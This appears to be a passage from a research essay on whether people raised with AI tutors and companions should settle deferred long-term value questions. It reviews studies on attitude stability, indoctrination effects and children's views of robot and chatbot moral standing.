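The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks it plausible that only people who existed at the time of the transition will end up with voting rights. Otherwise, he argues, power would go to whoever produced the most descendants. This would be a serious problem if people could create digital descendants by copying them, because a group could make a million new voters just before a vote. Shlegeris isn't recommending the restriction. One of his worries is that communities which had used AI to isolate themselves from outside ideas could remain a voting bloc forever.

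The restriction would still admit many people raised with AI, because they would already be alive at the transition. In the simple model, if the transition came in 2035, people under 19 would make up 23% of everyone alive at that time. Without longer lives, everyone older would be dead by 2099, leaving only voters raised with AI, and they too would all be dead by 2118. Counting only people who were already adults in 2026 would exclude people raised with AI, but the last of those voters would die in 2091. A restricted vote therefore avoids turnover only if medicine also extends lives a great deal.

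It would also have to be enforced against people who had done nothing wrong. Someone born in 2040 would pay taxes, obey laws and perhaps raise children for centuries without ever getting a vote. The danger of mass-produced voters doesn't justify this, because a society could limit copying, or let people divide their own vote among their descendants so that having more descendants gave a family no extra power.

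Another possible justification is that growing up with AI tutors and companions damages people's judgment, but that would require evidence that the damage is common and lasting. Under Vavova's rule, the older voters could not use the younger people's different opinions as evidence of damage. Such evidence would support excluding people with poor judgment of any age, which few democracies would accept.

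### Starting from a record of present values

Another possibility is for an AI system to work out what follows from the values people hold now. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the best-known proposal of this kind, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The system would determine what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would act where most of these wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want humanity to survive, so the system would protect humanity, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

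A simple example is a friend who asks for orange juice when the fridge contains only lemonade. You bring him the lemonade because you expect he would have asked for it if he had looked. Working out what billions of people would want about the far future is much harder. Arbital describes the proposal as much too difficult for anyone's first attempt at building advanced AI, so some delay is likely even on this plan.

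Yudkowsky would include every living person, even small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. Including children raises the turnover figures, because in the early years most people raised with AI are children. If the system consulted everyone alive after T years, the share raised with AI would be (T + 10)/83 in the simple model. This is 18% after 5 years, when no adults have yet been raised with AI, and 30% after 15 years. A record of adults' values made in 2026 would avoid this, but it would also exclude anything people learned from experience after that date.

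The proposal leaves out the dead, animals and people not yet born. Arbital argues that if caring about one of these groups is right, the improved wishes of living people will include caring about it. But Arbital admits that the same argument would equally support letting only the project's contributors decide, since their improved wishes should include caring about everyone else. So it adds the political argument that "everyone alive" is a simple group that people might agree on without a fight, and that those outside it can't withdraw their support.

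That may be a good way to prevent a war, but it is a weak answer to someone born in 2040, who will be able to object once she is old enough. Arbital also says that one reason to include powerless people is that they will be present in the future the system shapes, which supports her case. A commenter on the page doubts that everyone would agree on the group anyway. He imagines a woman with many children who wants future generations to count, and a rich woman who wants to weight people by their current influence. A cut-off date would also give people a motive to change who was alive on that date, for instance by having more children before it.

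Whether a record of present values is needed depends on how much the starting point affects the result. Suppose the ancient Greeks had run Yudkowsky's procedure. They valued glorious death in battle, and the procedure is supposed to let them discover what was wrong with that. If it can correct the Greeks, it should also be able to correct someone who spent her childhood with a sycophantic companion, and it would not matter much whether it started in 2026 or 2080. If it can't, people in 2026 who insist on using their own values are partly choosing the answer, and will need to explain why it should be their values that count.

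### The same people with different values

Plans that keep today's adults in charge depend on those adults staying roughly as they are. But MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to trust AI advisers more over time and to hand over more decisions to them, especially when they have no strong views. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) endorses Lara and Deckers' concern that people who let AI make their moral decisions will lose the ability to make them. Even adults who formed their first values without AI might lose the habit of questioning those values.

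*Beyond Ethical Alignment* also warns that an assistant working only from its user's stated principles could become an echo chamber. A quick reflection that asked adults for their values and had AI systems work out the details could become one too. It could keep the same people and leave their opinions unchanged, but remove most of the reason for reflecting.

Very long lives would worsen this problem. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious person might make herself permanently certain of her faith, or a party member might make his loyalty impossible to change. Others might alter themselves so often that after a few centuries they would have little in common with who they were in 2026. In either case, being born before chatbots would be very weak evidence of how well someone could answer a hard value question.

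### What would settle it

The importance of turnover depends mainly on how long the delay lasts and who is allowed to take part. The table uses the simple model to show what share of participants would have been raised with AI, counting the delay from 2026.

| Who takes part | 5 years (2031) | 15 years (2041) | 50 years (2076) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, with ordinary lifespans | 0% | 11% | 65% |
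| All adults, if nobody dies | 0% | 9% | 37% |
| Everyone alive, including children | 18% | 30% | 72% |
| Only people who were adults in 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By 2076, fewer than a quarter of the people in the bottom row would still be alive if lifespans stayed the same.

Nobody can know in advance how long the delay will be, but people can agree on the rules before the reflection starts. Which rules they should want depends on how growing up with AI affects judgment. If it harms judgment, a short delay or a record of older values would avoid some of the harm. If good AI tutors make people better at moral reasoning, the same measures would shut out the people best able to find the mistakes of 2026.

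## Whether values formed in childhood last

Growing up with AI can affect how people answer the deferred questions in 2080 only if its effects last through decades of adult life. The argument against deferral assumes they do. Nobody can test this yet on people raised with chatbots, because none of them has grown up. But researchers have tracked other adults' opinions over time and studied cohorts of children whose schooling changed abruptly.

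### Changed minds or changed people

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Supporters may have changed their minds, or they may have died and been replaced by younger people who had never agreed with them.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) turns these two explanations into models of how one person's opinions behave over time. In the *settled dispositions* model, a person has a fixed leaning by the time she is an adult. News or a bad mood may shift her answer on a given day, but she drifts back to that leaning. In the *active updating* model, she revises her latest opinion, and the revised opinion becomes her new starting point.

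*Panel data*, which come from interviewing the same people repeatedly, can distinguish the models if each person is interviewed at least three times. Suppose a survey asks Ana how strongly she agrees that parents should be able to read their child's chats with an AI companion. She answers 2 out of 5 in 2026 and 4 in 2028. If she has updated her opinion, the best guess for 2030 is 4. If she has a settled leaning, her two answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best guess is their average, 3.

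Ana's third answer alone would prove little, but thousands of people's answers show which guess does better. Kiley and Vaisey fit this equation to each survey question:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The number φ is the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if everyone has a settled leaning and moves towards 1 as more people update. β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

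One of their real examples is a yes-or-no question about whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary or mistakes, about half, or 129 people, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence that anyone had made a lasting change.

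### When opinions settle

The *impressionable-years hypothesis*, the best-known answer to when opinions settle, holds that people are very open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and that this openness then drops steeply and stays low for life. Krosnick and Alwin tested it in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989) against a rival hypothesis that people become gradually more resistant throughout life. They used election studies that had interviewed the same Americans repeatedly between the 1950s and 1980. A blog post reviewing the subject, *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), concludes that they found reasonable support for the impressionable-years hypothesis, and places those years between ages 18 and 25.

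Young adults might change their opinions more just because more happens to them, such as leaving home, starting work and meeting new people. *Opening "Openness to Change"*, a paper in *Political Research Quarterly*, addresses this by studying Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, because Americans of all ages lived through it. The results again supported the hypothesis, suggesting that young adults give more weight to the same news.

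If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, a chatbot that someone uses at 20 could matter more for her later politics than one she used at 8. The turnover model's cut-off would then be too low, because someone aged 15 in 2026 still has all her impressionable years ahead of her.

Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that many opinions settle even earlier. They tested 183 items on attitudes and behaviour from General Social Survey panels, each of which interviewed adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 items (about 40%). These included most questions about gender, family and race, and Kiley and Vaisey infer that most people have settled views on these subjects by 18. On most of the 183 items, less than 1% of people made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5%.

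Younger people updated more on some questions. On general political outlook, whether most people can be trusted, and whether doctors should let terminal patients die, signs of updating disappeared after age 30. But age made a consistent difference on only 22 of the 108 items that showed any updating, and older people updated more on 8 of those 22.

Gay rights were the most striking exception. All six questions about them showed updating, in a period when leading politicians, including President Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage. Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to younger people replacing older ones. Adults seem more willing to revise an opinion when an issue is prominent and leaders are changing sides. A long reflection would presumably make the hard value questions very prominent, so people may reconsider more during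 one than the stability of their opinions in ordinary times suggests.

The method also misses some change. If everyone moved in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the shift. Random errors in people's answers look like temporary changes of mind and push φ towards 0.5. Four years is also a short time. If each adult had a 1% chance of making a lasting change every two years, about 14% would make at least one in 30 years. With a 5% chance, about 54% would.

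Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that earlier researchers found so little lasting change because their panels were short. Using six much longer panel studies, he found that people did change persistently over their lives, partly depending on their earlier experiences, but that these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. The changes also varied more from person to person in younger birth cohorts.

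These findings are compatible because people can keep roughly the same place relative to others for decades even though many of them change a little. A woman who was much more trusting than her classmates at 20 will probably still be more trusting than they are at 50, even if all of them have become warier.

The case for deferral would also be stronger if values settled early. If most adults have fixed opinions by 30, the moral errors of the 2020s will mostly disappear only as the adults who hold them die. Someone who argues against waiting because childhood values last must explain why people with equally fixed values should decide now. But if adults keep updating, the adults of 2080 will have had decades to revise what a bad AI tutor taught them.

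### Germans who were children under the Nazis

Panel studies of adults show how stable opinions are but not where they came from. Nazi Germany provides an extreme test of whether schooling can instill them. From 1933 to 1945, schools taught racial hatred across the curriculum, and by the end of the 1930s young Germans also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

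Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in national surveys from 1996 and 2006, 51 and 61 years after the regime fell. The analysis covered about 5,300 respondents with German parents and grandparents, from 264 towns and cities. They answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including one about having a Jewish neighbour. Voigtländer and Voth classed respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, 6 or 7, to each of three questions, which were about Jewish influence, whether Jews were to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploited their status as victims.

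They compared people born in the 1930s with people born in other decades, allowing for differences such as education and sex. Of those born outside the 1930s, 3.6% were committed anti-Semites. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, or about two and a half times as high. The 1930s group's average over all seven questions was also 0.35 points higher, roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. When they compared only people born before 1950, who were closer in age, the gaps shrank to 3.9 percentage points and 0.20 points.

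Old age can't easily explain this, because people born in the 1910s and 1920s were even older but less likely to be committed anti-Semites. The result for the 1920s cohort is puzzling, since they had Nazi schooling too. The women in that cohort did show a raised share of committed anti-Semites, and both sexes had more hostile views on average. Voigtländer and Voth think the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which suffered very heavy casualties, so fewer of them survived to answer the survey.

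The comparison is limited because every German child of the time lived under the regime, so no group had the same childhood without the teaching. People born in the 1930s also went through bombing, defeat and hunger at ages when people born later did not. A child born in 1939 was only six when the war ended and would have had very little Nazi schooling.

Still, the finding fits poorly with the impressionable-years hypothesis. Germans born in the 1930s turned 18 between 1948 and 1957, so they spent their supposedly most open years in a country whose government no longer taught Nazi ideology. The difference was still there when they were in their sixties and seventies, so the effects of their experiences before 16 apparently lasted.

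Nazi teaching worked better on children from towns that were already more anti-Semitic. Voigtländer and Voth measured older prejudice by the share of the vote that small anti-Semitic parties won in German elections from 1890 to 1912. They estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4 percentage points in towns where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where the parties had averaged 10% of the vote.

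By contrast, the numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head did not predict where the rise was larger. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations had a larger effect than radio and film propaganda. That is plausible, but they could not test it directly, because schools taught the same things everywhere.

The effect may also have reached later generations. In places where an unusually large share of the 1930s cohort held extreme views, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more anti-Semitic, and older voting patterns did not fully explain this. If AI tutors had a similar effect, restricting them later would not immediately undo it. But about nine in ten Germans born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites, despite one of the most intense indoctrination efforts any government has made.

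### New politics textbooks in China

A textbook reform in China allows a cleaner comparison, though the intervention was much milder. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new high school politics textbooks, province by province, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. In each province, the first entering class to get the new books used them for all three years, while students who had entered a year earlier kept the old ones.

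In *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this timing to separate the effect of the books from other changes. Suppose province A switched for students entering in 2008 and province B for those entering in 2010. If trust in officials is 0.20 points higher among 2008 entrants than 2007 entrants in A, and 0.05 points higher in B, then 0.05 is probably a general trend among younger students, and the remaining 0.15 is the estimated effect of the new books. Permanent differences between the provinces cancel out because the method compares the change in trust rather than its level.

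Nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University completed the survey in April and May 2013, between about ten months and four years after leaving high school. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more and thought bribery less common and less effective. They considered China more democratic but were warier of unrestricted democracy and of free markets. These changes were all in the direction the government wanted and were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

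Other attitudes, including views on ethnic identity, showed no reliable change. Students felt slightly more Chinese, as opposed to citizens of the world, but the difference could easily have been chance. They became, if anything, less keen on environmental protection, contrary to what the government had hoped. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth.

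Behaviour changed even less. Students with the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but they did not differ significantly from other students in their political activity or in how often they had worked with ethnic minority classmates.

Students might have been repeating what they had learned to write in exams. Cantoni and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for personal opinions, mostly using questions from existing social surveys. Answers on trust covered the full range from 1 to 5. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors stayed the same, so the books had not simply made students more trusting or more polite.

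Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates took part. The response rate was similar among students taught from each set of textbooks, so the low response probably didn't create the effect, but students at an elite university may react to textbooks differently from other teenagers. The effect showed no sign of fading between the younger and older students. It is not known whether it will last until they are 60, and the German results can't show this, because Nazi teaching was much more intense.

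Effects of this size would rarely be noticeable in one person, but they could matter in a vote. If opinion on a question followed a bell curve and was evenly split, a shift of 0.2 SD would change the split to about 58–42. That would decide a simple majority vote but not reach the large supermajorities that Ord suggests for some irreversible choices.

### Keeping an opinion and being unable to reconsider it

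Both governments set out to teach children particular beliefs through schools, teachers and official textbooks. Most AI tutors and companions have no such programme. A government or company could give a tutor such a programme, and the Chinese study is fairly good evidence that some of what it taught would last for at least a few years. A sycophantic companion, by contrast, mostly agrees with what a child already thinks. The German results suggest that teaching lasts best where it confirms existing prejudice, so such a companion might entrench what children had picked up from family and friends, though no one has tested this.

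The two studies also measured opinions, whereas the argument against deferral is mainly about abilities. Suppose two Germans born in 1935 both tell an interviewer in 2006 that they would dislike having a Jewish neighbour. One has never had to defend the opinion and would drop it after an hour's conversation with a friend. The other has heard every objection and dismisses them all. They give the same answer, but only the second has lost the ability to reconsider. Neither survey tested how people responded to a good argument.

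A person can also give up everything she learned as a child and still reason badly. Someone who adopts the opinion of whichever chatbot she used last would score very high on active updating but would be a poor choice to settle a question about the far future.

### What would settle it for AI

A convincing study would follow children into their thirties and compare those with different exposure to AI tutors and companions. It would need to measure their values and reasoning before they used AI much, since heavy users may have differed from the start. Where possible, researchers should assign the AI tutors by lottery. If a country introduced the tutors region by region, researchers could make the same comparison as Cantoni and colleagues.

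Interviews at 25, 30 and 35 would supply the three answers that Kiley and Vaisey's test requires. At each interview, researchers could also give people a strong argument and an equally well-written weak argument against something they believe. Good deliberators should change their views more in response to the strong argument, and some of that change should remain at the next interview.

If heavy users reasoned worse at 16 but had caught up by 35, that would be a real harm to teenagers but not a reason against deferral. If the groups still held different opinions at 35 but responded equally well to good arguments, that wouldn't be a reason against deferral either, unless one assumed that the heavy users' opinions were wrong. Evidence that heavy users still failed to respond to good arguments at 35 would strongly support the case against deferral, particularly if a lottery had decided who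 got the AI.

Eight-year-olds who joined such a study in 2027 would turn 25 in 2044 and 35 in 2054. By 2054, nearly a third of adults in the simple turnover model would already have been raised with AI. The study's participants would also have grown up with the AI products of the 2020s and 2030s, which may be a poor guide to what children are using by then.

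## Whether children see minds and moral standing in robots and chatbots

One of the deferred questions is who counts morally, and AI systems may be among the candidates. People who grew up talking to machines would then have to decide whether any machines have *moral standing*, meaning that mistreating a machine can wrong the machine itself and not only its owner. If they granted standing to machines that feel nothing, they might give up resources, or refuse to switch off a dangerous system, for nobody's benefit. They might also deny standing to machines that can suffer, and so allow cruelty on an enormous scale, because software is easy to copy.

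Nobody knows whether people in 2080 will be more likely to see minds in machines that lack them or to miss minds in machines that have them. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), claims that current chatbots are conscious go beyond the available evidence and expert consensus, but the machines of 2080 may be very different. The number of people who believe a machine has a mind won't settle the question either. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* points out that people's impression of a mind in a system isn't evidence that it has one. Stein considers it a catastrophic error to treat machines as persons, but experiments on children can't test that view, because they can show only what children believe and why.

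### Thinking, feeling and mattering

A child may call Alexa clever without thinking it can suffer. Psychologists therefore ask separately about *agency* (abilities such as planning, remembering and self-control) and *experience* (states such as hunger, fear and happiness). Whether it is wrong to mistreat something is a separate question.

In a 2007 study by Gray and colleagues, adults blamed things more if they saw them as having agency, and wanted to protect them more if they saw them as having experience. A baby can't plan but can suffer, so nobody blames it and almost everyone wants to protect it. The adults in the study gave robots some agency and very little experience. If children see robots the same way, they might hold a machine responsible for what it does without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

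### The robot in the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a humanoid robot and 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug (94% gave it one). Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of the dark, but she put it in the closet anyway.

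A hidden operator controlled Robovie, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling it. Each child then answered questions for about 50 minutes. The table shows the share of children at each age who gave a particular answer.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
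| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| Robovie should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| A person can't own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

Across all ages, 54% of the children objected to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which a child had to give a moral reason and extend the judgment to a country where people do this all the time. Only 31% passed it for Robovie, but even for a person only 74% did.

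Most of the children gave Robovie a moral standing between a person's and a broom's. They thought it deserved its turn in the game, but few minded if someone owned or sold it. When asked if Robovie was alive, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and the other 38% wouldn't choose. One described it as "half living, half not".

With 30 children at each age, the gap between 57% and 70% on the closet question is only four children, too few to show that concern peaks at 12. The difference between the 15-year-olds and the younger children is more reliable. On a scale that combined 14 moral questions, the 15-year-olds averaged 5.6 and the younger children 8.6.

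Robovie's script may have raised all these numbers, because the robot told the children that it had feelings. Companies can decide whether their products make such claims. Kahn and colleagues were uneasy about building robots that claim qualities they may never have, but also about building humanlike robots that let people treat them as objects.

Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, had 120 children, aged 8–9 or 14–15, interact with either a robot that families could buy or a similar character on a screen. An assistant then hit the robot or character with a book. Most children judged that hitting the robot was morally wrong. Children were less likely to say this about the character on the screen, and the older group was less likely than the younger to say it about either. Results from humanoid robots may therefore overstate children's concern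 for chatbots, which usually have no body.

### Do children protect what they think can feel?

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports four experiments with 415 children and 156 adults from the United States and Canada. In the first, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed and insulted Drew. Drew was another boy for some children, a robot for others and a toy bear for the rest. The children rated Drew's abilities, and how much Drew was hurt, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

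The children gave the robot almost as much agency as the boy (2.19 against 2.26), but less experience (1.75 against 2.50). Adults who answered the same questions in the second experiment gave the robot a fair amount of agency (1.79) but hardly any experience (0.34). Children and adults therefore disagreed much more about whether the robot could feel than about whether it could think, and even more about how badly the incidents had hurt it (2.40 for children, 0.76 for adults).

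In a third experiment, 148 children aged 5 to 10 were asked directly whether it was okay to push or insult each target. Children who attributed more experience to a target disapproved more of mistreating it. Attributed agency also predicted disapproval, but about half as strongly (a coefficient of 0.13, compared with 0.24 for experience). Older children attributed less experience and agency to the robot and found mistreating it more acceptable.

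In the fourth experiment, each of 151 children received four tokens and could keep them to exchange for a prize or give some to a boy, a robot, a bear or a rock. Agency and experience now predicted giving about equally well (0.11 and 0.12), so the evidence that children protect mainly what they think can feel is stronger for what they say than for what they do. Some children even gave tokens to the rock, but they may have been pretending or trying to look generous in front of the experimenter.

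Pretence is less likely to explain the results with Robovie. Kahn and colleagues note that most children kept their views through a long interview in which the researchers sometimes challenged them. They also cite an experiment by Rachel Severson, who asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a thing could feel. Children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog but not about a robot dinosaur.

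### Wrong to hit it, or just wasteful?

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of two household machines, the voice assistant Alexa and the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba, and of a humanoid robot called Nao. They asked the children what each machine could do and how people should treat it. The questions fell into three groups, roughly about whether the machine has experiences, has a mind and deserves moral treatment. Children who gave a high answer to one question in a group tended to give high answers to the others.

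On a scale from 0 to 3, children gave Roomba 0.66 for mental abilities, Alexa 1.06 and Nao 1.19. They also rated Nao higher than Roomba for experiences (0.83 against 0.35). But they objected about equally to hitting or yelling at each of the three, with averages between 1.84 and 1.95. If they objected mainly because they believed the machines had feelings, they should have objected much less to mistreating Roomba.

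Part of the explanation may be that children know not to break other people's things. One 10-year-old said that yelling might damage the microphone, while another said "the robot will actually feel really sad". Both answers count as objections to yelling at the machine, but only the second child treated it as having moral standing.

Children also held machines partly responsible for harm. When Alexa said something that made a person cry, 24% thought it did so on purpose, but 79% thought it could have chosen not to. Older children were more likely to think a machine had to follow its programming.

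*Empathy or Utility* (Oh, Zhang and Xu, 2025) provides the best evidence that children can favour treating AI well without thinking it has feelings. The researchers randomly assigned 80 children aged 4 to 8 to make up a story with either an AI or a human partner, then asked how people should treat that partner and why. Children thought people should treat both well. They talked about needs and feelings when explaining why for the human, but for the AI they mostly wanted to keep it working, and they denied that it had feelings or basic bodily needs.

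The denial of feelings is hard to reconcile with the fairly high ratings in Reinecke's first experiment, given how young these children were. The difference may be because Reinecke's robot had a humanlike body, or because the children in Oh's experiment had just used the AI, whereas Reinecke's had only heard a story. Whatever the reason, a survey that asked only whether it is okay to be mean to a chatbot would wrongly count many children as believing that AI has moral standing.

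### Generative AI

Less evidence exists about the kind of AI that children use today. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 American children aged 6 to 10 a "SmartBot" that wrote stories and made pictures on request. Nearly all the children (95%) said it was not alive and only 22% said it had feelings, but 49% said it could think for itself. They followed the familiar pattern of attributing a fair amount of agency to the bot but little capacity for experience.

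Belief in the SmartBot's humanlike qualities did not fall significantly with age. Langer and colleagues suggest that generative AI, which has no body, might weaken or delay the decline that other researchers found with robots. That is possible, but their sample of 37 children is too small to show it. The correlation with age was −0.19, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.14, which includes a substantial decline. The questions may also have been poor, since children gave Ms. Shelby, the human in the story, only 0.54 out of 1 for experience, even though the items included being alive and having feelings.

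*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of children under 18 who used chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Children often held two views of a chatbot at once, and their social and moral responses to it could seem contradictory. Features such as a humanlike persona and supportive companionship encouraged children to see chatbots as human, and even chatbots presented as non-human characters could have this effect. A company that changes its chatbot's personality may therefore also change what children believe about the chatbot's mind.

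A parent's presence may also affect how children respond to a chatbot. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) measured brain activity while children used a chatbot alone and with a parent. Children who strongly believed that it could see or hear showed more activity in one region linked to social reasoning when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined them. One explanation is that parents help children make sense of the chatbot's odd replies. But brain activity is only an indirect sign of what a child believes, and it can't show whether the belief will last.

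### Why the decline with age may not continue

In most of these experiments, older children saw less mind in machines and less reason to treat them well. That trend may not mean that children raised with AI will grow out of such beliefs, and Kahn and colleagues warned against drawing that conclusion even about their own participants. They estimated that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a partly moral being, and without adults in the study they couldn't tell how views change after that age. Teenagers might just be the most sceptical age group.

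The children in these studies also grew up with few machines that could hold a conversation. Kahn's team finished its interviews by about 2010. Reinecke and colleagues began their third experiment before the COVID-19 pandemic, and Flanagan and colleagues tested some of their participants in April 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A 6-year-old and a 10-year-old tested in the same year grew up with similar technology, so a difference between them is probably an age effect. Comparing children with adults is riskier because they grew up with different technology. If a hypothetical 2030 survey found that 70% of 8-year-olds and 20% of 40-year-olds think people can wrong a chatbot, the children might outgrow that view or keep it as adults.

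| Cause of the gap | Age 8 in 2030 | Age 40 in 2030 | The same children at 40, in 2062 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age effect only | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Cohort effect only | 70% | 20% | 70% |

Whether children raised with AI will keep seeing minds and moral standing in robots and chatbots depends on why such beliefs decline with age. If the beliefs fade because children's thinking matures, these children will probably lose them too. Flanagan and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation, noting that older children also attribute fewer humanlike qualities to animals and spirits, so the decline may not be specific to technology.

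But older children may instead be learning what the adults around them think, and they may learn something different once the adults are people who grew up with chatbots. Gökçe Şahin worries that humanlike AI could distort children's ideas about it, and suggests reminding young users that they are dealing with a "tool". Telling children that a companion is a tool implies that it has no moral standing, which is a question that deferral would leave to later generations. California already requires that minors be reminded that a companion is an AI, and that reminder leaves the question open.

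Children may also become more sceptical by seeing machines fail. A 6-year-old told Flanagan's team that Alexa couldn't get upset. She had tried to upset it, and it only said, "I'm not sure about that." A modern chatbot could give a much more convincing reply. If children learn from such failures, those who grow up with better machines would learn this later or not at all.

The evidence on whether more contact with machines makes children more or less sceptical is thin and conflicting. Flanagan and colleagues found no significant effect of exposure to technology, but they only counted how many types of device a child had encountered, not how often the child used them. Jayathilake and Ma cite research in which more frequent users of a text chatbot saw it as more humanlike. That correlation can't show whether use changed their beliefs or people who already saw the chatbot as humanlike chose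 to use it more.

### Asking later children the same questions

Researchers could separate the explanations by putting the same questions to children born later, at the same ages. Children born after ChatGPT's release will start turning 15 in late 2037. If researchers repeated the Robovie experiment with them and about 37% again objected to putting the robot in the closet, growing up with chatbots would seem to make little difference at that age. If 70% objected, the earlier decline would seem to be a poor predictor for children raised with AI. Kahn's groups of 30 would be too small to detect smaller changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 37% to 50%, researchers would need about 225 teenagers in each cohort.

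Researchers comparing cohorts would need to show each one the same old machine as well as a current one. Otherwise, a rise in concern might only be due to machines becoming more lifelike. They should also question older adults at the same time. A rise in sympathy among people of every age after, say, a scientific discovery about AI consciousness would not be a result of growing up with AI.

The questions should cover thinking, feeling and moral treatment separately, and ask for reasons, so that worry about a broken microphone isn't mistaken for a belief that the robot has moral standing. Reinecke and colleagues also want to know what children would do if protecting a robot conflicted with protecting a human. Researchers could also give people evidence about how a machine works and see if they revise their view of its feelings, since the ability to reconsider may matter more than the opinion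 when people settle deferred questions.

Researchers could start now by interviewing Kahn's participants again. The youngest are at least in their mid-twenties, so the interviews would show whether the scepticism of 15-year-olds lasts into adulthood. Learning what people raised with chatbots think at 40 will take much longer, because the first children born after ChatGPT's release won't reach that age until late 2062.

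## Whether agreeable AI companions remove the conflicts that teach children fairness

The people who take up the deferred questions will have to decide who counts morally. They will also have to reach agreement with others who count just as much and want something different, and nobody will have the authority to impose an answer. Children first practise reaching this kind of agreement when they quarrel with friends over toys and turns. An AI companion doesn't want the toy and usually takes the child's side, so a child who spent much of her time with one might get less practice.

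### Why Piaget thought equals teach each other fairness

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the classic reason for thinking that such quarrels matter in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), which drew on conversations with many schoolchildren from Geneva and Neuchâtel. According to the Centre Jean Piaget's summary of the book, *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant*, he distinguished unilateral respect, which involves coercion, from the mutual respect that peers develop by cooperating. Piaget writes in the book that the rules adults impose on a child are at first external, a matter of "sheer authority". When a child disagrees with her father, she usually gives in, so she doesn't have to work out why the rule makes sense.

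Suppose Noor and Felix, both eight, are playing a video game with one controller. They have agreed to swap whenever the player loses a life, but Noor is good at the game and has now played for 20 minutes. Felix grabs the controller. On Piaget's account, their quarrel could then go like this:

1. Neither can command the other. Felix needs Noor's consent if he wants to go on playing with her, and she needs his.
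2. Each hears a rival claim. Felix says it's unfair that he has hardly played, and Noor says he agreed to the rule.
3. Each has to give reasons. Felix says the rule was supposed to let both of them play. He suggests a timer, but Noor says it would cut her off in the middle of a level.
4. They agree on a new rule. They will swap after ten minutes, once the player has finished the level.

Felix has now learned that two people can make a rule together and change it for good reasons. Killen and Smetana (2015) explain in *Origins and Development of Morality* that Piaget thought children at first equate morality with obeying authority, and outgrow this by age 8 to 10, mainly through dealing with peers. They say this thesis is still radical because most people assume that parents teach children morality, while Piaget thought parents' authority held back their children's moral development.

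When a child wrongs a friend, the friend's reaction also shows her what she has done. According to Lumen Learning's *Influences on Moral Development*, children cry or yell when someone wrongs them, but not when someone merely breaks a convention. Other children use this difference in reactions to work out which acts are morally wrong.

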